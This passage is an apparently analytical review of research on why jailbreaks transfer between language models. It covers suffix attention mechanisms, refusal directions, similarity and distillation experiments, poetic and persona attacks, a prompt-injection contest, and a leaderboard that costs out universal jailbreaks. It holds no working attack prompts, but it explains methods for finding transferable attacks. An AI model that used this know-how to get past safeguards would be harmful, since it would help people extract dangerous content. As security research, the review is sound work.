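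To find out how the suffixes worked, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked all attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the reply. Almost every attack then failed. For most suffixes, the block still defeated more than 60% of the attacks when the researchers supplied an agreeable opening themselves, so the suffix does more than get the model to open with an agreeable word. They also took failed attacks and replaced the attention output at the formatting tokens with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most then succeeded.

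They measured the suffix's influence with a dominance score. Let y be the total attention output at the last formatting token and s the part of it that comes from the suffix. The score is

dominance = (s·y) / (y·y).

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and everything else (1, 0), so that y = (4, 2) and y·y = 20. The suffix has a dominance of (12 + 2)/20 = 0.7, the request has 0.1 and the rest has 0.2. The scores always add up to 1, so the suffix's score can rise only if the score of something else in the prompt falls.

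GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten instructions to comply. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest. The pattern held among attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text cut the success rate on a set of difficult attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, to 16% on a small Qwen model and to 24% on Llama 3.1 8B.

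Ben-Tov's team explained how a suffix works across requests on one model, so these results are again about universality. They may still bear on transfer if separately trained models have the same weak point. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a shared weak point in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, when they left out the formatting tokens that follow a request. Llama 3 8B then refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%, Llama 2 7B 85.3% instead of 100%, and Qwen2 7B 81.3% instead of 98%. In all three models, refusal seems to depend partly on those tokens, which are close to where a suffix sits.

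Dominating attention may not be the only way such strings work. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) placed GCG's tokens before the request, and the attacks on a Llama model succeeded even though attention at most layers stayed on the request. That study measured attention from the reply, whereas Ben-Tov's team measured it from the formatting tokens, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

### Is there only one direction?

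Ball's three measures assume that one direction captures refusal in each model. Later work suggests that this approximation is useful for harmful requests but poor for refusal in general. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing to help with crimes, declining tasks beyond the model's abilities and asking for missing information. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6.

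Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests of every kind, much as a single direction would, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. But when Joad's team removed the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests while still declining about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

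Even refusals of harmful requests may involve several directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of directions that all control refusal and found sets with up to five dimensions in every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A suffix could then weaken refusal along a direction that Ball's push does not measure, and this weakening might account for some of the seemingly harmless orthogonal shift. That could help explain why the coefficients for the orthogonal shift differ so much between models, but nobody has tested it.

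The direction's meaning is also unclear. Arditi's team named it for its effect and noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Zhao and colleagues found that the models they studied encode harmfulness and refusal separately, harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the formatting tokens. When they asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "yes", but pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "no".

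Some jailbreaks in their tests reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. So even if a suffix shifts a harmful request's refusal score to match that of a harmless one, the model may still represent the request as harmful.

### Small models and unusual strings

Every model in Ball's study has 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023. Outsiders can't measure the push on the closed products that matter most to attackers, because computing it requires a model's activations. Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to larger or proprietary models.

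GCG suffixes also do poorly against many newer models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tuned suffixes on Qwen3 4B for a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The suffixes succeeded roughly 22% to 30% of the time on much larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Explaining how GCG suffixes transfer therefore addresses a shrinking part of the practical problem. Yu's results suggest that the push may also apply to readable prompts, but Ball's team did not include any in their regressions.

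### The same text in two models

This account describes what a successful suffix does inside a model. Even where it holds, it doesn't explain why the same suffix should push two separately trained models away from refusal.

An adversarial suffix is an input, so it can have the same effect on two models even if their refusal directions look unrelated in the models' internal coordinates. Transfer depends on whether both models respond alike to a string of tokens that neither developer intended.

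Models may respond similarly to readable prompts because of their meaning, as Chao's team suggested, but it is harder to explain why they would respond similarly to gibberish. Part of the reason may be that developers teach refusal in similar ways. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions, so that removing only one is less likely to disable it. Models trained on similar stock refusals might therefore share weaknesses. Ball's study can't test this because it measured transfer between only one pair of models. Finding out which shared features matter requires many pairs, some more alike than others.

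## 2025 and 2026: similarity between models as a predictor of transfer

In June 2025, Angell and colleagues published a study large enough to test whether similar models share jailbreaks. They used 20 open-weight chat models from three families (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen), with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The later version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026), argues that jailbreaks transfer because models represent inputs in similar ways. A representation here is the list of activations that encodes an input at a given layer of a model.

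The researchers combined 33 jailbreak techniques with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to make 10,329 prompts. They drew ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 models, for a total of about two million responses. The team used ready-made prompts and did not tune them on any of the models, so overfitting to a source model can explain little of the result. The comparison shows whether the same prompts tend to work on two models.

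### Strength and success

The StrongREJECT judge scored each response from 0 to 1. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores of one model's ten responses to a prompt, then

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀.

A prompt that gets nine refusals and one response scored 0.9 has a strength of 0.09 but a success of 0.9. A prompt that scores 0.6 every time has 0.6 for both. The distinction matters because responses to the same prompt varied widely. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

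Sampling ten responses per prompt still misses jailbreaks that rarely succeed. The study's lead author, Angell (2026), said in a talk that ten was "nowhere near enough". Some prompts counted as failures on a target model therefore probably work on it occasionally.

### Which prompts a model places close together

Angell's team compared models by checking which prompts each one represents as close to each other, using a measure from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number because the count of numbers per token varies, from 2,048 in the smallest Llama in the study to 8,192 in the largest ones, and even models of the same size develop their own internal coordinates.

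They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, and recorded its activations at the last token of each one, about 80% of the way through the layers. For every instruction, they then found the 100 others whose activations were closest. The similarity of two models is

similarity = (neighbour links that both models have) / (neighbour links that at least one model has).

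Suppose an instruction's three nearest neighbours are {a, b, c} in one model and {b, c, d} in another. Both sets contain b and c, and four instructions appear in at least one set, so the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The full measure pools the links of all 10,000 instructions.

When each model has 100 neighbours per instruction, a similarity of 0.28 means that two models share about 44 of them on average, because 44 / (200 − 44) = 0.28. Two random sets of neighbours would share about one.

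A similarity measure based on nearest neighbours doesn't change when all of a model's activations are rotated. Two models can therefore be very similar by this measure even if a direction that represents refusal in one represents nothing in particular in the other. This makes the measure suitable for text attacks, which give both models the same input, but not for attacks that change activations directly.

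Angell's team used harmless instructions so that the measure would not simply reflect how each model refuses. But they chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which may make the relationship look slightly stronger than it would at a depth fixed in advance.

### What the AUROC does and does not measure

For each pair of models, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. A prompt counted as successful if its best score on the target was at least 0.5. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target is stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

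Suppose two prompts that work on the target have source strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, and two that fail have 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of a working and a failing prompt, the working prompt is stronger in three (all but 0.3 and 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. If 200 of 1,000 prompts work on the source but only ten work on the target, and those ten are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 although only 5% of the successful attacks transferred. If the target is so weak that 95% of all prompts work on it, whatever their strength on the source, the transfer rate is 95% but the AUROC is about 0.5. Angell described the success rates in his data as "actually pretty low".

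This property also makes the AUROC a better indicator of resemblance between models than the transfer rate is. Demontis and colleagues had shown for image classifiers that an attack can transfer because the target resembles the source or because the target is fragile in general. A fragile target has a high transfer rate from almost any source, but not necessarily a high AUROC. However, Angell's team averaged the two directions of each pair, which hides differences like the one Ball's team found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

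### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models were more similar, though Angell described the overall correlation as loose. No very similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Within this set of models, high similarity was therefore enough for two models to share jailbreaks, but it wasn't necessary.

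Prompts that work on almost every model probably explain some of the transfer between dissimilar models. A persuasive rewrite of a request is a better attack than the same request with its vowels removed. If most models share this ranking of techniques, a prompt's strength on one model will help predict its success on any other, which would raise the AUROC of every pair, even when the two models have little else in common.

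The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers took as a sign that it grows stronger with scale. But only six of the models are that large: three 70-billion-parameter Llamas, one Gemma and two Qwens. They form just 15 distinct pairs, four of them within a family. (The study counts 380 pairs in total, but that treats each direction separately, and the averaged AUROC is the same both ways, so there are 190 distinct values.)

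Pairs from the same family were generally more similar, but their developers may also have trained them on the same data, distilled one from the other or taught them to refuse in the same way. Any of these could make the same jailbreaks work on both models without similarity being the cause. The judge could also make jailbreaks appear shared if it makes the same mistakes on models that write in the same style. Angell acknowledged in his talk that similarity might only be a proxy for the actual cause.

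A member of Angell's audience gave a counterexample. A model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such cases could exist, but argued that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for comparison than harmful ones, so finding a correlation with them is stronger evidence.

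Meade's team had already built models close to those in this counterexample. They gave the same pre-trained Llama 2 different kinds of safety training, and suffixes from other models worked on some of the resulting models but almost never on Meta's chat version. If these models represent harmless prompts similarly, as their common origin suggests, they would be an exception to the rule that very similar models share jailbreaks. Angell's 20 models are all chat models whose developers had trained them to refuse, so the rule may hold only among models with roughly comparable safety training.

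### Training one model on another's harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. They then developed attacks on the student and tested them on the teacher.

In each of three pairs, the student came from a different family than the teacher and trained on the teacher's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. The researchers never asked the teacher to respond to a harmful request. They also mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student had written before the training, because fine-tuning tends to erode a model's safeguards. When they left these refusals out, the student's safety training broke down completely, according to Angell.

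Similarity rose in all three pairs. Between Gemma 2 27B (the teacher) and Qwen2.5 14B, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to about 59 shared neighbours per instruction. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs in the main comparison had a similarity above 0.5.

The researchers then took the prompts from the original set that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. This average rose during distillation in all three pairs, whether the threshold for a strong prompt was 0.5, 0.9 or in between. Angell called the gains somewhat marginal, though they were larger for the bigger models.

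Neither the teacher nor the prompts had changed, so the average could only have risen because different prompts now counted as strong on the student. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student at first and 20 of them work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 20%. If distillation teaches the student to refuse 40 of the 80 that fail on the teacher, the rate rises to 20 out of 60, or 33%, even though the same 20 prompts work on the teacher. The student has become a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses, as the hypothesis predicts. The introduction to the 2025 version describes the higher average as prompts becoming "more effective on the teacher", but the teacher is no easier to attack with those prompts.

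A second test avoids part of this problem. The team used GCG to tune new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, then tried both sets on the teacher. The suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in all three pairs. Angell describes the improvement as marginal for the smallest models, close to 50% for the next pair and larger for the biggest. Because these suffixes were new text, some of them may have jailbroken the teacher on requests where suffixes from the original student had failed.

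### Did similarity do the work?

The experiment is good causal evidence that training a model on another model's harmless answers makes it a better stand-in for developing attacks on that other model. It is weaker evidence that neighbour similarity is the reason, because distillation also changes other things.

One of these is style, because a student that learns from a teacher's answers also learns how the teacher tends to begin and phrase them. GCG searches for a suffix that makes a particular text likely. In this experiment, the student itself generated that text, so after distillation the text probably read more like the teacher's own answers. Suffixes tuned towards such a text might transfer better even if the two models' representations had not moved any closer.

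Fine-tuning on any data might also change how a student responds to attacks. Angell said the team didn't have enough evidence to tell whether the changes came from the particular teacher or from the extra training alone. Researchers could test this by distilling two copies of one student, each from a different teacher, and attacking both teachers with suffixes tuned on each copy. If resemblance matters, each copy's suffixes should work best on its own teacher.

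Training a small Llama on a larger one's answers barely changed their similarity, perhaps because both had already learned from the same data. If this distillation still increased transfer between them, similarity could not explain the increase.

Transfer also did not follow the same curve as similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. Angell's team suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while an attack's success depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it also means the measure captures only part of what changed.

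Distillation on harmless answers may pass on a teacher model's resistance to jailbreaks as well as its weaknesses. AIM, a well-known role-play prompt, initially had an average strength of nearly 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B largely resisted it. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, AIM became much weaker on Qwen too. This happened with only one of the 33 techniques, and Angell warned against drawing broad conclusions from it.

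Angell compared this to subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In the best-known example, researchers prompt a model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers shows the same preference. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much undesirable behaviour is passed on this way. They altered two teachers' behaviour to varying degrees and trained students only on harmless data. If refusal habits are passed on the same way, a distilled student may be a better stand-in for its teacher because it has learned when its teacher refuses, and the greater similarity on harmless prompts may be a side effect.

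### Persona prompts and ciphers

The ICLR version adds a comparison of attack types, in which persona-style prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell uses "persona" broadly, to include fictional characters and requests that another model has rewritten to sound educational or endorsed by experts. The ciphers include ROT13, which shifts every letter by 13 places, and prompts with the vowels removed.

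According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, persona prompts transfer because they are ordinary language, which different models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. In 2023, Chao's team gave much the same reason why readable prompts transferred better than suffixes.

A simpler explanation is that some targets can't decode the cipher. In an example from Angell's talk, a model received a malware request whose vowels had been removed. It responded as if to an ordinary question about connecting to another computer and explained a standard tool for doing so. The judge would correctly record a failed attack, even though the model's safeguards didn't cause the failure.

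For a cipher, the success rate is roughly

(share of requests the model can read) × (share of those that it answers).

Suppose the source model can decode 90% of the encoded requests and the target model 20%, and each answers half of the requests it can decode. The attack then succeeds 45% of the time on the source and 10% on the target. The difference comes entirely from how many requests each model can decode.

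This had already happened with GPT-3.5 and Base64 in Wei's tests, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 and several ciphers in Zhu's. Researchers could find out how much it matters in Angell's data by sending each model harmless messages in the same ciphers, then comparing transfer only between models that could decode them.

The two explanations overlap, since a model that can't decode a message must represent it differently from one that can. But they make different predictions about more capable models. If decoding is the main obstacle, ciphers should transfer better between these models, at least until developers train them to refuse encoded requests. If ciphers exploit quirks of particular models, greater capability should make little difference.

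The success of persona prompts can also be explained largely without similarity between models. Angell said that they were the most successful attacks overall as well as the most transferable, and a prompt that works on most models will have a high transfer rate between almost any two of them. A fairer test would compare persona prompts and ciphers that are equally strong on the source model and equally readable to the target model.

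Angell also suspects that different jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses. Suffixes appear to work by suppressing the refusal direction, while persona prompts seem to rely on the competing objectives that Wei's team described. If so, a single similarity score can predict transfer on average but won't explain why a particular attack fails.

### Weaknesses inherited from a released model

Many companies build products by fine-tuning another developer's released model, because training one from scratch is expensive. The product and the released model share most of what they learned, and this is probably the most direct way for two systems to become similar. Soft prompts had already transferred between fine-tuned versions of the same Llama 3 model.

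Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether jailbreak text does the same. They used GCG to make prompts on several released models and tried them on five fine-tuned descendants of each. In every case, prompts made on the model a descendant came from transferred significantly better than prompts made on an unrelated model. In the study's scenario, the attacker can't send test messages to the fine-tuned product and needs to know only which public model it came from.

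Tan's team define transfer as the share of all prompts that work on both models, so it is lower when the source model is hard to break. The fairest comparison is therefore between how often one source's prompts work on its own descendants and how often they work on other models. Even then, some groups of descendants may be easier to break than others.

The researchers also tested whether activations inside the released model could predict transfer. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict which of the prompts that broke this model would also break a fine-tuned descendant. The probe could tell the two groups apart without any information from inside the descendant. When the researchers used it to guide the search for new attacks, those attacks transferred better. So the features that the probe detects seem to contribute to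 transfer, and they exist before fine-tuning.

The ancestors that Tan's team call "pretrained" had already gone through safety training before release, so their descendants could inherit a weakness from pre-training, from the original developer's safety training or from both. Meade's results suggest that safety training matters a good deal. If a company fine-tunes a finished chat model, the new model probably inherits more of that model's particular weaknesses than it would if the company started from the raw pre-trained model and added its own safety training.

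Distillation can create a similar connection between models from different companies, even if the models share no parameters. Angell's experiment makes the 2023 conjecture about Vicuna and ChatGPT more believable, because training on harmless answers alone improved transfer between model families. The experiment can't show how common such links are among commercial products, and developers rarely disclose how much of their training data came from competitors' models.

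### Models that make the same mistakes

Ordinary test results also suggest that models from different developers have more in common than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models in a Hugging Face dataset and 71 in HELM, another collection of test results, and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

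If models picked their wrong answers at random, they would agree about 12.7% of the time in the Hugging Face data. Every pair agreed more often than that, and 97.5% of pairs in HELM agreed more often than HELM's own random baseline. Two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Models with shared characteristics agreed more, but so did more accurate models, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

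In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Asking several chatbots and trusting the majority therefore protects a user from wrong answers less than the number of chatbots suggests.

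Two models can agree on a wrong answer without being alike. Some wrong options are so tempting that almost any model would choose them, which the Colombian study says is a frequent cause of such agreement. A faulty answer key would have the same effect, because accurate models would agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting options by comparing a pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer.

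For example, suppose two models each get 40% of answers wrong, independently of each other. Both are wrong 16% of the time and at least one is wrong 64% of the time, so both are wrong in a quarter of the cases where either is. If other models give the same wrong answer 80% of the time when both are wrong, this pair should do so in about 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the cases where either is wrong. Only agreement above 20% would suggest that these two models have something particular in common.

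Studies of jailbreak transfer need a similar correction. A role-play prompt that works on nearly every model is like a tempting wrong option, and its success on two models is little evidence that they are similar. Angell's team could compare each prompt's success on a target with its average success on all the other models to see whether similar pairs still share more jailbreaks than expected. The high AUROC of some dissimilar pairs might then be less surprising.

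### Are models becoming more alike?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models trained on different data, even different kinds of data such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of a single underlying reality. Learning which animals resemble each other, for instance, helps both a model that predicts text about cats and one that classifies photographs of them.

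Angell's team see their results as support for the hypothesis, because the link between similarity and transfer was stronger among larger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found greater agreement between accurate models, which also fits the hypothesis. If models keep converging as they improve, jailbreaks that depend on the meaning of a prompt should transfer more widely, even between models from companies that share neither data nor parameters.

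Converging on a model of reality would not, however, make models refuse the same requests. A chatbot's developer decides whether it should play an amoral character, and facts about the world can't settle that choice. In Wei's tests, a role-play prompt that usually worked on GPT-4 never worked on Claude, although both models could presumably understand it. Two models may represent a prompt almost identically and still respond differently because only one developer trained against that kind of prompt.

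## 2025 and 2026: tests on deployed commercial models

Angell's team compared models' activations. People who test commercial products can't do this, and can usually only send attacks and read the responses. Their results are easy to misread because "the same attack" can mean three things. Testers may send every system the same text, express the same technique in different words for each system, or run the same search method against each one separately.

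A test measures transfer in the strict sense only if it uses the same prompt text on each system. If a search method instead finds a different prompt for each of two systems, both have some weakness, but the weaknesses may be unrelated.

### One template for many models

In April 2025, the security company HiddenLayer claimed that a single prompt template worked on nearly all major models. A template has fixed wording with a gap for the request, so the claim is that largely the same text worked across models. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when such findings cause alarm. The claim may also be weaker than it sounds, because people can say a template "works" on a model even if it succeeds on only one request in fifty.

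Whether a fixed template works can depend heavily on whether the model reasons at length before it answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *from safety research prompt to cross model universal*, reports that another such template succeeded on 99.4% of 179 harmful requests with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When the tester switched on the model's reasoning, the rate fell to 23.5%. On the later Kimi K3, it fell from 20% to zero. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seemed to accept the requests at once and use the extra thinking to add harmful detail. These rates come from a single run, but the drop on Kimi K2.5 is far too large to be chance.

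### Harmful requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies (*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, 2025). The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and more than 90% on some companies' models. The researchers did not tune the poems on any of the models, so the result shows how widely the poems worked, but not whether a poem that works on one model is especially likely to work on another.

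The average of 62% is about 310 of 500 responses. Since some companies' models exceeded 90%, the same poems must have succeeded less often than average on others. The success rate for any single model is imprecise because each poem accounts for five percentage points. A model that answered 12 of the 20 poems could have a true rate between about 39% and 78%.

In a larger experiment, the researchers had the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse, using five of the handwritten poems as style examples. These versions succeeded about 43% of the time. This is better evidence that verse itself matters, because the same requests in prose provide a comparison. It is less clear how much verse adds. The largest reported increase over prose is 18 times in the abstract but three times in the introduction, perhaps because they group the results differently.

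Three of the 25 tested models, all open-weight, also judged the responses by majority vote. They counted any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, a lower bar than StrongREJECT's, which requires specific and convincing help. Human raters largely agreed with the models' labels on 600 of the responses, but they used the same criterion.

Poetic jailbreaks fit Wei's idea of mismatched generalisation, since safety training presumably includes few harmful poems. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) makes this connection and notes that the poetry study had not yet been peer reviewed.

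### Attacks moved from one agent to another

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. The contestants used prompt injection, giving an agent text that makes it act against its instructions. The attacker either types the text into the chat (a direct attack) or hides it in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page (an indirect attack).

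*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes attacks on AI agents in 44 simulated settings. The attackers tried to make the agents break each setting's rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 successes. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Every model broke its rules in every setting at least once, but this only shows that the same search method, paying people to find attacks, eventually worked on each model.

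The organisers also tested transfer directly by taking attacks that had succeeded on one model and trying them on each of the others. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, as in Angell's data. Attacks from almost any source worked on weaker models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that had broken the more robust models transferred best.

That last finding bears on the question, which Ball's team could not settle, of whether attacks from a well-defended source work better or only seem to because the target is weak. Here attacks from many sources were tried on the same targets, so weak targets can't explain why some sources produced better attacks. But participants earned prizes for their total number of successes, so they had good reason to try one text on several models, and an attack the organisers credited to one model may have started on another.

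This is a particular problem for OpenAI's o3, one of the two sources whose attacks transferred best. It was added to the contest late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models. Some of the attacks that broke o3 probably transferred well because participants had developed them on those models. The other source, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is better evidence that attacks developed on a robust model transfer well.

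The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per setting, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings. With ten attacks per setting, where one success was enough to count as a break, the figure approached 100% for most models, but it is a poor measure of how well any single attack works.

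Results for a single template are more informative. The same wording, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded in 58% of settings on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on each of Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. So the template transferred between companies, though less often than among Google's models.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

The most systematic comparison of commercial safeguards comes from FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that researches AI security. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the main models of four companies in July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI).

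The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. Some frame a request as a story or an unfinished document, while others appeal to authority, encode the text or send a fixed follow-up message. The team expected developers to have patched well-known prompts, so it usually wrote new versions. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, from which a program chose 1,000 combinations at random and one experienced tester designed 500 more.

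The researchers fixed each combination before testing began and did not adapt it to a model's answers. They left out adaptive methods such as GCG and PAIR. All four models received the same 1,500 attacks, so any attack that broke two of them used the same text on both.

Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and half stated a harmful purpose. The researchers first tested every attack on eight requests per area. They tested attacks that succeeded on at least four of these on 24 others, and then tested those that succeeded on at least half of the 24 on all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one area.

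| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert attacks that were universal (of 500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requests that the weaker models would have answered anyway inflated success rates in Shen's tests, but they don't explain this gap. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none.

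The automated judge probably made the counts too low. It counted a response as a success only if the response complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful information that the researchers had listed in advance. Compared with human verdicts on 600 responses, the judge wrongly passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If these error rates held for every request, an attack that succeeded 90% of the time would be scored at about 69%, below the threshold. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the counts don't show how useful the answers would have been.

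Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal biology jailbreaks that experts had found on Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks in the other four areas. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks.

### How many attacks worked on both weaker models

At least 116 of the 500 expert attacks must have been universal on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The technical report doesn't give the overlap, but 385 of the attacks were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, for a total of 616, which is 116 more than the number of attacks tested. The overlap could be as high as 231. Each attack that was universal on both models passed the threshold in at least one area on each, though not necessarily the same area.

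At least half of the expert attacks that broke Gemini therefore also broke Grok. This high transfer rate between two companies' products may only mean that Grok was easy to break. Since 77% of all the expert attacks were universal on Grok, about 178 of Gemini's 231 would have worked there even if success on the two models were unrelated. An overlap well above 178 would suggest that the models share particular weaknesses. An overlap near the minimum of 116 would mean that attacks that worked on Gemini were *less* likely than the others to work on Grok. For the random attacks, the totals don't guarantee any overlap.

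The results for individual techniques suggest that the two models share some weaknesses but not others. Timm and colleagues give examples of three techniques that raised success fairly consistently on both models and in all areas, and three whose effect varied. In each model, the expert attacks worked best in the same areas as the random ones, so the tester had mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search also found.

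Many attacks broke one or both of the weaker models but neither of the stronger ones. These results are harder to interpret because the stronger models may have different weaknesses or may simply be harder to break. As with Meade's suffixes, distinguishing between these explanations would require direct attacks on the stronger models, which the study design did not include.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

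FAR.AI also estimated how much an attacker who had its software would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. Its headline figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the search by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the researchers made a second estimate for someone who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first reliable one. It is approximately

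cost = (price per attempt) × (attacks tried before one succeeds) × (attempts per attack).

The estimate assumes an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests and keeps it if at least four succeed. The attacker then tries each remaining attack on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to be fairly confident that it is universal. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one attack in ten passes the short test, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack on average, so the search costs 0.05 × 50 × 17.5, or about $44. Without the short test, it would cost about $258. The researchers also raise the estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because such attacks are harder to find by chance than the same number of unrelated ones.

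By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. These estimates exclude the work of building the software, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates these results. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but the technical report requires success in only one area and lists no universal biology jailbreak for that model.

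For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak is at least about $14,200. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such attacks would succeed. The lower limit is the cost of finding a successful attack if the true share were 0.3%, so a longer search without success would have raised it. But even a share just below 0.3% could leave nearly 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million possible combinations.

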